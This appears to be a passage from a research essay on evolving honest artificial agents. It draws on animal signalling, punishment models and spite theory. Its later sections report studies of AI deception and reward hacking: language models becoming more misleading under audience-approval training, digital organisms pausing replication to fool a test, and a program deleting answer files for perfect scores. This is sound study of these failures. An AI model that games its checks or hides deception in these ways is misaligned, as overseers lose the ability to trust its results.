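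Penalties deter deception if hiding it reduces fitness enough. Suppose a forager checks for witnesses before it shows a false light, to avoid detection, and loses feeding time as a result. At P = 4 and a detection rate of 15%, it does worse than an honest agent if the checks reduce its fitness by more than 0.25 per lie.

A larger penalty's deterrent effect can also outweigh the selection for better hiding if good hiding requires several mutations. Suppose it takes two, and the first only reduces the detection rate from 30% to 22%. At P = 4, a deceiver with the first mutation still loses 0.1 per lie. If it lies once in a life with a baseline fitness of 10, its fitness is 1% lower, and its line will contain about 100 agents on average before it dies out. Any of them might acquire the second mutation. At P = 9, its fitness is 12% lower and the line will contain only about eight agents. The larger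 penalty therefore leaves fewer chances for the second mutation to arise, even though good hiding would be more valuable.

Learning could remove this protection, because an agent may discover in one lifetime what would take evolution many mutations. However, if the program subtracts the penalty only from fitness, agents never experience it while alive, so they can't learn from it to hide their lies. They may still learn to hide them from their victims.

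### Honest signals can be cheap

A designer might worry that penalties for deception burden honest agents too. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animal signals stay honest because they are wasteful. A peacock's tail shows its owner's quality because a weak male couldn't sustain one. If honesty always depended on waste, honest foragers would have to waste food to be believed.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proved that signals can be honest without being wasteful. In their simplest example, an animal loses nothing by advertising any quality up to its true quality, but dies if it advertises more. All the animals advertise truthfully, so signalling harms none of them.

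The penalty for cheating doesn't have to be so drastic. Suppose that rivals give way to an agent according to the strength it advertises, and each extra point of advertised strength gains it 1 unit of food. If it loses 1.5 units for each point of exaggeration, it does best by advertising its true strength, which carries no penalty. Honesty depends on how steeply the penalty rises as an agent departs from the truth. Lachmann and colleagues constructed smooth cost functions of this kind for a standard model of courtship, in which honest signallers lost less than 0.01 units of fitness.

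Measuring the resources honest animals put into a signal can't show whether the threat of punishment keeps them honest. An experimenter has to make an animal signal falsely and see what happens to it.

Lachmann and colleagues also expect easily produced signals to work when the two sides share an interest or when the receiver can verify the claim. A sparrow's black bib takes little energy to grow, but a rival that doubts it can start a fight. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before she mates, so she has to rely on a tail that is hard to produce. Foragers can easily verify a light over a box by looking inside, but not a promise to share food next week.

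Another advantage of penalties from receivers is that senders can't evolve to make them smaller. If the deterrent is instead the resources needed to produce the signal, selection favours senders that use fewer, and the signal may lose its value. Senders can still evolve ways to avoid detection by receivers, which the model doesn't include.

### Wasps with false faces

Female paper wasps of the species *Polistes dominulus* have black spots on their faces. High-ranking females tend to have more spots with wavier edges, which researchers call a "broken" pattern. Growing a broken pattern has no obvious drawback, so we might expect weak wasps to fake one.

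*Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* (Milius) describes how Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale (2004) tested how wasps treat others with false facial patterns. They used model-aeroplane paint to make some wasps' patterns more broken and others' less broken, and they painted control wasps without changing their patterns. Unaltered wasps fought unusually long against wasps with false patterns, but the control paint did not make fights worse. According to Scientific American, wasps that looked too strong and wasps that looked too weak were both harassed more. Tibbetts and Dale suspected that some behavioural or chemical cue gave the false signallers away.

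Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, examined the behavioural explanation. They painted some queens to look stronger, gave others a hormone treatment that makes queens behave more dominantly, gave a third group both treatments, and gave a fourth group neither. Queens without a real treatment received harmless paint or plain solvent instead. They then put each queen with an untreated rival of similar weight from a site at least 5 km away and watched the pair for two hours. They ran 81 trials, about 20 per group.

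| Treatment | Aggression from the rival | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Low | Stable |
| Stronger face only | Significantly higher | More reversals of rank |
| More dominant behaviour only | Low | Often unsettled after two hours |
| Both | Low | Stable |

Rivals therefore responded to a mismatch between face and behaviour. A queen with a false face escaped punishment if her behaviour matched it, as expected if rivals detect a bluff by testing how the bluffer fights.

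Punishing a bluffer also benefits the punisher. A wasp that keeps fighting a strong-looking but weak rival can win a higher rank than it would by trusting the rival's facial markings. The attack deters bluffing as a by-product, so Tibbetts and Izzo don't need to assume that wasps make sacrifices to keep signals honest.

*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports a similar experiment on a cooperative fish, with a more precise measure of the penalty. Researchers darkened or paled a stripe on the fishes' faces. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much.

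Being attacked may also change how a wasp behaves afterwards. *Paper wasps punish rivals with poker faces* (BBC Science Focus) reports that, after their fights, painted bluffers had lower levels of juvenile hormone, which is associated with dominance and aggression. A penalty that an agent experiences in this way can affect learning as well as selection.

However, receivers don't always check whether a signal is honest. In brief contests over something of little value, wasps tend to accept a rival's facial markings without testing them. Tibbetts and Izzo also cite experiments on other species in which animals with false signals rose in rank unchallenged. Facial spots also can't settle every contest between wasps, since many queens in Spain and Italy have yellow faces with no spots, as Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011) note in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes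 dominulus Paper Wasps*.

The experiments show that false signals can bring a penalty, but not that the penalty would keep working as cheats evolved. The researchers applied the paint themselves, so no line of wasps had a chance to evolve a better bluff.

### Liars that rarely lose

*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) was inspired by the wasps. It simulated 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength. Each agent signalled a caste, and at the start 85% of them lied about theirs. An agent that met a rival could flee or fight. The agent from the stronger caste won the fight, and between agents of the same caste, the one with more resources usually won.

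In the harshest version, low-caste winners took 25% of an honest loser's resources and 50% of a dishonest loser's. Middle-caste winners took 50% and 75%, and high-caste winners took 75% and 100%. When an agent's resources fell below a tenth of its starting amount, the program replaced it with a new agent of the same caste. The new agent copied the signalling strategy of the richer of two randomly chosen members of that caste.

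After two million encounters, almost no liars remained in any caste. When the researchers halved the penalties along with the other main settings, lying disappeared from the middle caste, but about a third of high-caste agents still lied. These liars were three to four times as rich as honest agents in their caste.

A liar is penalised only if it loses a fight, and high-caste agents can lose only to one another, so they have a lower effective detection rate than other agents. A designer who relies on victims to punish liars may have the same problem with the most capable agents.

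At a tenth of the original settings, lying in the high caste didn't decline. We can't infer much from this about whether lying benefited agents, because an average of only one high-caste agent died per run, so there was almost no selection.

### When cooperation returns

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of policing liars. In each round of the game, the program drew five of 100 agents. Each could contribute 1 unit to a common pool, which the program tripled and shared equally among the participants. An agent does best by taking a share without contributing.

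Defectors openly refuse to contribute. Deceivers also contribute nothing, but they appear to cooperate, so ordinary punishers leave them alone. Loners stay out of the game and receive a fixed 0.3 units. Pool-punishers pay in advance for a system that fines defectors, while peer-punishers fine individual defectors after the game and pay for each one. Interrogators look for deceivers and punish those they find. Hybrids punish defectors and also interrogate deceivers.

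Deception also takes effort in the model, and it takes more when there are more agents to fool, when trust is low and when more interrogators are present. A setting called communicative skill reduces the effort in all three cases. The researchers set it at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Every simulation began with 100 defectors and ran for 100,000 rounds. Agents tended to copy strategies that brought higher payoffs and occasionally switched at random. Under strong imitation, they always copied the better strategy. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times. In the table, "cooperators" includes every agent that contributed, such as punishers and interrogators, and the rest are loners.

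| Enforcement available | Deceivers possible? | Cooperators, weaker imitation | Cooperators, strong imitation | Free riders, strong imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool- and peer-punishers | No | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Pool- and peer-punishers | Yes | 19% | 20% | 62% |
| Pool-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 19% | 19% | 59% |
| Peer-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 20% | 20% | 60% |
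| Pool-hybrids | Yes | 14% | 13% | 60% |
| Peer-hybrids | Yes | 28% | 77% | 16% |

Peer punishment worked almost perfectly against open defectors but failed once agents could pretend to contribute. Replacing the peer-punishers with interrogators reduced deceivers from 29% to 21% under strong imitation, but defectors rose from 32% to 38%, which a designer measuring only deception would have missed.

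Cooperation returned only with peer-hybrids and strong imitation. The payoffs suggest that peer-hybrids did better than pool-hybrids because they give up less payoff to punishment as free riders disappear, whereas a pool-hybrid gives up payoff to maintain its punishment system even when nobody defects. In an evolutionary search, the nearest equivalent of strong imitation would be to copy the higher-scoring agent every time.

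On average, 74% of agents in the resulting population were peer-hybrids and only 3% were ordinary cooperators, so honesty depended on most agents policing the others. The share of peer-hybrids varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

Larger penalties for deception reduced the number of deceivers in every version that had interrogators, but increased total cooperation only in the two versions with hybrids. With pool-hybrids, the penalty began to help only above 800, whereas the standard value was 0.8.

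When Sarkadi and colleagues raised communicative skill to its maximum, deception won even against peer-hybrids. At that setting, the chance of catching a deceiver is zero, so penalties have no effect. The researchers set the skill level and deceivers could not evolve a higher one, so the success of peer-hybrids was shown only for deceivers whose skill stays fixed. Language models trained with lie detectors may not meet this condition, since training may change how well they evade the detector.

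### Who pays for detection

Catching liars takes time and energy. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, argue that receivers will settle for easier, less reliable signals when a full assessment takes more effort than the extra information is worth. An agent that inspects its neighbours also protects others that don't, which gives each agent a reason to leave inspection to the rest.

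In the model by Sarkadi and colleagues, ordinary cooperators contribute a tax of 0.5 units to support punishers and interrogators. Raising the tax favoured peer-hybrids when they were available. But when no agent could catch deceivers, a higher tax led to more deception, because cooperators were taxed for enforcement that didn't affect deceivers.

Inspectors' incentives can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries* models inspectors who pursue their own gains and finds that, under a wide range of conditions, a larger fine leads them to enforce the rules less often and leaves violations unchanged.

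Suppose that inspecting a signal costs an agent 0.1 units, always reveals a lie, and earns 1 unit if it finds one. As with the inspection of partners, lying settles at the level where inspecting just breaks even, which here is 10% of signals. The inspection rate settles where lying just breaks even, at g/(g + P). With g = 1, raising P from 4 to 9 halves inspections from 20% to 10% of signals, but the share of lies stays at 10%.

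A designer can avoid this by having the search program inspect a fixed share of signals, whether or not it finds many lies, but this uses computing time that could have tested new genomes. Another option is to give the penalty to the inspector, much as the winning agents of Clark and Kimbrough take more from dishonest losers. With a reward of 4 units instead of 1, lying would settle at 2.5%, but inspectors would then also gain from accusing honest agents.

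### False accusations

Suppose that the program wrongly accuses an honest agent with probability f. Honesty then brings an average loss of fP, and lying pays when

q < (g + fP)/(g + P)

With g = 1, P = 4 and f = 0.05, the detection rate needed to deter lying rises from 20% to 24%. No penalty, however large, deters lying unless the program is more likely to catch a liar than to accuse an honest agent.

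Even a low rate of false accusations can harm many honest agents when liars are rare. In a population of 1,000 agents, of which 20 lie, a detector that catches 30% of lies and wrongly accuses 5% of honest agents would penalise six liars and 49 honest agents.

Suspicion may itself produce apparent evidence of guilt. Sarkadi and colleagues cite the Othello error from psychology. Othello takes Desdemona's distress as a sign that she has betrayed him, but she is distressed because he doesn't believe her. A detector that looks for signs of stress could similarly mistake an honest agent that has learned to expect penalties for a deceptive one.

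Mistakes also harm honest signallers. In the model by Lachmann and colleagues, honest agents lose nothing if receivers read signals perfectly, but they do lose if receivers sometimes misread a true signal as an exaggeration. Selection then favours clearer signals, or it may favour silence if agents can't make their signals clear enough. In the numerical example, an honest forager loses 0.2 units on average by using its lamp, so it does better to keep the lamp dark unless it gains more than that from signalling. Honest agents would also gain by becoming harder to inspect, which would make the remaining liars harder to find.

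Checking accusations a second time can reduce the number of honest agents penalised with few extra tests. Suppose that an independent test confirms 90% of true accusations and 5% of false ones. The program runs it only on the 55 accused agents and then penalises, on average, about five liars and two or three honest agents. The overall detection rate falls only to 27%, still above the threshold. The two tests must make different mistakes, though, because an agent in Desdemona's position would fail repeated tests that look for distress.

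## The view that selection breeds only better concealment

A penalty for lying removes only the liars that a detector can catch. Sceptics therefore expect every attempt to select for honesty to produce agents that look honest, the most successful being those that hide their lies best. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that, for AI systems in general, training objectives cannot select against all deception.

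### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. An agent's fitness depends only on what the scorer can register.
2. If nobody detects an agent's lies, the scorer cannot distinguish it from an honest agent.
3. Deception brings gains of its own, such as food that a rival would otherwise have eaten.

Together they imply that an undetected liar outscores an honest agent and leaves more copies. Suppose a search program gives foragers points for meals, inspects some of their light signals, and deducts points for any lies it finds. A forager that lies only when it isn't being inspected loses no points and eats more than an honest one.

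Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars pollute less during official tests than on the road. The US government meant to reward clean cars but rewarded passing the test. Human societies have also punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without breeding them out. Many people with such inclinations restrain themselves when somebody might catch them, so they escape punishment and pass the inclinations on to their children.

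Grouping clones counters the third premise. A lie that only moves food from one clone to another doesn't benefit their shared genome, so neither does hiding the lie. Group scores also remove the benefit if the search copies whole groups. They avoid the second premise too, because they can reflect the damage from a lie even when the lie goes undetected. A liar that starves its groupmates lowers the group's food count no matter how well it hides.

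Partner choice weakens the second premise by adding observers, since a forager may fool the search program and still lose its partners. It can also defeat the third if, as in Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive lowers fitness more than deceiving others raises it. Letting the search read inherited drives weakens the first premise, because the scorer then measures more than behaviour. Penalties are the most vulnerable to this objection, because they weaken the second premise only for detected lies and increase the benefit of hiding the rest.

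Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that a deceiver able to escape detection arises. Experiments are needed to find out how easily this happens.

### Robots that evolved to hide food

In Floreano and colleagues' signalling experiments, unrelated robots under individual selection did worse when they could signal. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) traced how such signalling develops over 20 runs of 500 generations in the same kind of arena.

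They first made every robot light its lamp at random, half of the time. Robots that found the food stayed beside it, so even random flashing revealed where it was. After generation 2, the area around the food was significantly brighter than the rest of the arena, and after generation 9 the robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

Mitri and colleagues then let the genes control the lamp. They measured how much the light revealed about the food's location, using the same entropy index as in the experiments on relatedness, which runs from 0 for no information to 1. The index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. It would have this value if the food lay in the brightest quarter of a robot's view about 52% of the time, rather than the 25% expected by chance, and equally often in each of the other three quarters.

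A robot that lit its lamp at the food drew competitors, so selection favoured robots that kept their lamps off there. The index fell steeply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light their lamps near the food than near the poison.

However, the index levelled off above zero after roughly 50 to 100 generations, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. The proposed explanation is that as the light revealed less, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up beside the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less food. Selection would then have become too weak to remove the mutations that kept restoring the light.

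The data support this explanation only moderately. The correlation between the robots' attraction to light and the selection pressure to go dark averaged 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. When the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination to a hundredth of their earlier values after generation 250, robots lit their lamps near the food a third less often, as the explanation predicts. But the light revealed about as much about the food's location as before, because the robots also foraged better and crowded around the food more.

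Weak selection left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit their lamps near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and slightly more than a third were over twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

The robots evolved to suppress an accidental by-product of feeding, so selection can favour concealment even when no agent signals deliberately. Their suppression stayed incomplete because selection eased off as rivals responded less to the light. A search program with a fixed rule goes on penalising every lie it catches, so concealment could go further there. A designer who still catches a few liars in each generation may be seeing only the clumsy minority that mutation keeps producing.

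### A proof about capability and deception

The robots evolved concealment in one arena, which doesn't mean that concealment has to evolve. Harris offers a general proof for AI systems that design their own successors.

Harris replaces the random, roughly reversible mutations of biology with a tree of programs. The tree starts from a single program, branches each time a program designs a successor, and never leads back to an earlier design. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its descendants receive. People decide that amount, but they don't control which successors a program designs. Fitness doesn't have to rise, because every program might design a slightly worse one, and fitness could then fall towards zero.

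A condition called η-locking rules this out. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. If the fitness that programs in the tree can reach has a finite upper limit, f*, average fitness converges to f*.

To see why, choose a threshold a slightly below f*. Some line of locked copies has a fitness above a, so it multiplies by more than a in each generation. The rest of the population can't keep up:

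- Programs with a fitness of a or less multiply by at most a.
- Unlocked programs with a fitness above a may multiply faster, but at least a share η of their offspring join the locked lines above the threshold. The remaining offspring represent growth of at most (1 − η)f*, which is less than a if the threshold is close enough to f*.

The locked lines above the threshold therefore take over. Since this works for any threshold close to f*, average fitness approaches f*.

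Deception matters when people's judgement helps to decide which programs get computing power. Harris gives each program a capability c and a deception strategy d, and assumes that their contributions to fitness add up:

f = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3. The population converges to the highest possible total, which is 13. If the average contribution of deception stayed at 2, the average total could never exceed 12, so both contributions must reach their maximum.

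The proof assumes that any level of capability can be combined with any deception strategy, that a program's deceptiveness doesn't affect how capable its successors are, and that deceiving doesn't reduce capability. Suppose instead that a deception strategy worth 3 uses so much computing power that capability contributes only 6. The deceptive program then scores 9 and the honest one 10. If no milder deception scores above 10, the population converges to honesty, because the convergence result needs only locking and a limit on fitness. The population also converges to honesty if evaluators catch lies so often that every deceptive strategy lowers fitness on average.

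The proof therefore shows what follows if the third premise is true, but not that it is true. As in Heller and Mohlin's model, the outcome depends on whether deception lowers fitness more than it raises it. The assumption of independence could also be wrong in a way that supports the sceptics, if the skills that make a system capable also make it good at deceiving.

Harris's model leaves out people's responses to what the AI systems do, so its evaluators never change how they judge. The result also describes a limit after endless generations and doesn't indicate how soon deception would spread.

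### What an audience rewards

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model is trained to keep the behaviour an audience approves of. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. They then trained the model on the message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

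The set-up closely fits the first two premises, because the audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions, biographies or articles they were based on. A separate language model later compared the messages with these sources. The table gives the results for the second version.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | False or misleading messages after training |
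|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also increased in both models. Some of the relative increases are large, but the 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts amounts to about three more posts in every hundred.

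Falsehood can explain only part of the models' success. Llama's win rate in sales contests was 5.9 percentage points above an even split, while the share of its pitches that were misleading rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for about a twentieth of the gain. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that false claims were responsible.

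One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description didn't mention, which might well help to sell the watch. Other errors had no obvious appeal. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which would hardly win over many readers, and an error is only unreliability when there is nothing to gain from misleading people.

Selecting for approval tended to let falsehood increase, as we would expect from Harris's model, but Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular.

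### Fooling an automatic test

Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective scores. Systems might still find ways to score well without doing what people want, which researchers call reward hacking, but Harris expects that selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving human evaluators.

An experiment with digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete, suggests that automated tests have a similar weakness. As *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes, Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

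Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop replicating, so the test program measured no improvement and let them live.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. A mutant that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. It faced the test only when the mutation arose, but its descendants could replicate faster for many generations, so losing half of these mutants did not stop the trait from spreading.

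No human judged these organisms, and replication rate is about as objective as a measurement can be. Even so, stopping during the test spread because it caused the test program to give a wrong result, which makes it functionally deceptive if we count the program as the one deceived. Harris's remedy would remove selection for fooling people, but organisms that fool the test would still be selected.

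Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism couldn't hide from this check and still benefit from replicating faster, because the check measured the benefit itself.

The solution is harder to apply to foragers because extra food gained by lying looks the same as extra food gained by skilful searching. A designer would have to measure what the victims lose, as a group score does.

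Objective scores can also fail without any concealment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a search for repairs to faulty software in which one evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and it and all its peers then received perfect scores. Researchers eventually obtained working repairs by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviours, so a search that exploits one flaw after another doesn't necessarily continue to do so forever.

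### Agents that believe their own signals

A designer might try to read an agent's beliefs instead of relying on its behaviour. Hendrycks imagines an AI system that can assert only what it believes to be true, so people could uncover its plans by asking about them. But selection might then favour systems with convenient false beliefs.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people evolved to deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a falsehood doesn't show the signs that can give away a conscious liar. Self-deception also saves the mental effort of lying, and it can soften retaliation if others discover the truth. They explain how one mind can be both deceiver and deceived by pointing to divisions within it, such as the one between conscious and unconscious memories.

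If artificial agents could deceive themselves in this way, Heller and Mohlin's condition for stable honesty would be harder to meet.

The evidence for the theory is incomplete, though. Even sympathetic commentators pointed out that von Hippel and Trivers relied mainly on studies of what happens within one person, because little research had tested whether self-deception helps to fool others. Hendrycks cites a finding that 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field, which shows that people overrate themselves but not that others believe them.

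False beliefs can also harm the agent that holds them. A forager that believes an empty box is full will light its lamp sincerely, but also waste time looking inside. It avoids this loss only if the belief that controls its lamp is separate from the one that steers it to food. A designer who reads agents' internal states should therefore compare the information that guides their movements with the information that guides their signals. A mismatch could reveal a deception that the agent's own reports would not.

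### Domestication or natural selection

Hendrycks also claims, more broadly, that natural selection will shape AI systems and tends to favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that domestic animal breeding may be a better comparison. They agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection: systems vary, some leave more successors than others, and successors resemble their predecessors. But dog breeding meets these conditions too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. They think we should expect selfishness only from blind selection, and that Hendrycks's premises don't establish that selection will be blind.

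Hendrycks considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection unhelpful here, because competition limits what people can choose. Companies select the systems that keep them competitive, and a developer who breeds an unselfish system may lose to others who don't. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers or regulators demanded safety. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has many uses and its workings are opaque. But they note that breeders selected plants and animals for centuries without understanding genes.

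*The Selfish Machine* accepts that a selfish AI system that understood how people were selecting it would be expected to hide its selfishness, but argues that this presupposes the selfishness that selection is meant to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, AI systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

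Ofria's organisms weaken this reply. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and Ofria decided which mutants could live. Yet the organisms evolved to hide the trait he was selecting against. A mutation that stopped replication in response to certain inputs was enough, so they didn't have to be selfish or understand the test beforehand. However, Ofria noticed that replication rates were rising and eventually found an effective response, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a designer.

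Dog breeders can observe their animals throughout their lives, whereas a search program may test an agent's honesty only briefly. Breeders of obedient dogs also select for obedience itself. Darwin distinguished such deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. A search that scores foragers only by their food count is closer to unconscious selection. The designer deliberately selects for food but not for honesty, so liars that eat more will still leave more copies.

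## Whether honesty inside a group extends to outsiders

Agents that evolve to be honest with each other may still deceive outsiders. Copying and group scoring discourage a lie because the victim's loss lowers the fitness of the liar's own genome or group. If the victim belongs to a rival group, its loss doesn't count against the liar, and may even help the liar's group if the two groups compete for places in the next generation. The people who run the search are outsiders too, since they carry none of the agents' genes and their losses don't appear in any group's food count.

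The signalling robots provide little evidence on this point, because each colony foraged alone in its arena. Better evidence comes from the theory of spite, from bacteria that poison their competitors and from simulations of early human warfare.

### How relatedness becomes negative

Hamilton's rule, rb > c, can favour spite only if r is negative. This sounds impossible if r is the probability of sharing a gene, but r compares the victim with the other competitors. Let Q be the probability that the victim carries a particular gene of the actor's, and let Q̄ be the same probability for an average member of the competing population, counting the actor itself. Then

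r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

This is negative whenever the victim is less likely than the average competitor to carry the gene.

Suppose five foragers with genome A and five with genome B share an arena. The genomes have nothing in common, and the ten foragers compete only with one another for ten places in the next generation. A forager picked at random from the ten carries A's genes with probability 0.5, and a B forager carries them with probability 0, so the relatedness of an A forager to a B forager is r = (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1.

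Now an A forager gives up 1 unit of fitness to destroy 3 units of a B forager's. Since b is −3, rb is 3, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours the attack. We can check this by adding up the gains and losses. The two foragers lose 4 units between them, but the number of places is fixed, so each of the ten foragers gains 0.4 units from the reduced competition. The attack is spiteful because it leaves both foragers worse off, the attacker by 0.6 units and the victim by 2.6. But the attacker's four clones gain 1.6 units in total, so genome A gains 1 unit overall.

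The result changes if the foragers also compete with a large outside population that contains hardly any copies of A. Outsiders then take some of the places the attack frees.

| Share of competition inside the arena | Gain to each of the ten foragers | Overall change for genome A | r between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | +1 | −1 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0 | −1/3 |
| None | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, gives the general formula, which comes from a model of bacterial warfare. If a share k of the group are the attacker's clones and a share a of competition takes place inside the group, then

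r = −ak/(1 − ak)

Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, revised W. D. Hamilton's conclusion that spite could evolve only in tiny populations. They argued that the relevant population is the set of individuals competing for the same places, which can be tiny even in a large species. Local competition therefore favours spite, just as it hinders altruism. Spiteful individuals can do better than their groupmates while lowering the whole group's success, so spite helps them only if they compete within the group.

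Gardner and West expect spite to be most common when a group contains a moderate share of the actor's kin. Attacks can't help kin if none are nearby, and a group made up only of clones contains no victims. But a lone stranger among clones can still be in danger. With seven clones, one stranger and purely local competition, r is −7, so the clones could give up almost 7 units of fitness to destroy 1 unit of the stranger's, and their shared genome would still benefit. The robots in the relatedness experiments avoided this problem because they couldn't recognise the stranger and their program chose parents from the whole population.

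### When harm is selfish rather than spiteful

An agent without any relatives nearby can also benefit from harming others. Suppose that N unrelated agents compete for N places, and one of them harms another at random. Its relatedness to the whole population, itself included, must average zero. It is related to itself by 1, so its relatedness R to each of the others must satisfy 1 + (N − 1)R = 0, which gives R = −1/(N − 1). If the attack destroys b units of the victim's fitness, Hamilton's rule favours it when

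cost < b/(N − 1)

If the victim loses b = 9 units and there are N = 10 agents, the attack gives the attacker an advantage when the attacker loses less than 1 unit. If N is 1,000, the attacker must lose less than about 0.009 units. In a contest between two agents, the attack gives an advantage whenever the victim loses more than the attacker.

*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) shows that such indiscriminate harm is selfishness, although Hamilton and several later researchers described it as spite. Suppose the attacker in the group of ten gives up 0.8 units to destroy 9. The attack frees 9.8 units, and a tenth of this, 0.98, returns to the attacker through reduced competition. The attacker finishes 0.18 units ahead, so it makes no net sacrifice.

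Much of the confusion about spite comes from counting the attacker among the bystanders who benefit from reduced competition, which makes part of its own gain look like a benefit to relatives. Patel and colleagues separate the attacker, its victims and the bystanders, and measure the attacker's relatedness to its victims (r) relative to its relatedness to the bystanders. If the attacker chooses victims at random, they are as closely related to it as the bystanders are, so r is zero and spite can't evolve. True spite requires the attacker to target victims that are less closely related to it than the bystanders are.

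Biologists had suggested that animals might hold "super-territories", areas larger than they need, out of spite. In the reanalysed model, animals evolve territories the same size as in the original, but a large territory benefits its owner because the owner's offspring face fewer competitors. The best territory size is inversely proportional to the population, so halving the population doubles the best size.

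Gardner and West argued that an attacker's gain from reduced competition doesn't make the attack selfish, whereas a later paper by Patel and colleagues, including West, counts this gain as a direct benefit. Both approaches predict the same behaviour, but the distinction matters to a designer because spiteful and selfish attacks have different remedies. Preventing agents from recognising their kin removes the opportunity for spite, but it doesn't stop an agent that attacks at random. Enlarging the competing population works against both kinds of harm.

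True spite seems to be extremely rare in nature. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) says this is partly because it is hard to show that an animal will never benefit from the harm it does, and partly because hurting others is seldom the best way to help relatives.

Spite may not always require kin recognition. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024) describes a model in which individuals evolve to damage later generations' environment, even though this lowers their own fitness. They don't discriminate between victims, and the behaviour can evolve in local populations of 50. An evolutionary search that reuses the same arena across generations without repairing the damage might create similar conditions.

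Letting agents change partners may not be a reliable safeguard either. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) shows that costly harm can emerge when the interaction network evolves together with the agents' behaviour.

### Small tournaments, relative scores and visible tags

Several practical conclusions for an evolutionary search seem to follow, although they are inferences from the theory and not experimental results.

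Small tournaments should encourage agents to harm each other. If ten foragers meet in an arena and only the best of them leave copies, each has only nine rivals, even if the whole population contains thousands of agents. Choosing parents from the whole population gives each agent many more rivals, which removes most of the benefit of harming any one of them.

Scoring agents relative to their opponents can undo this remedy. Suppose each forager's score is its own food minus the average food of the other N − 1 foragers in its arena. Destroying b units of one opponent's food raises the attacker's score by b/(N − 1), so selection favors the attack under exactly the same conditions as in an isolated tournament, even if the program then compares the scores of a million agents. A designer who subtracts the average to correct for an easy or difficult arena could avoid the problem by using the average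 food of other groups in an identical arena.

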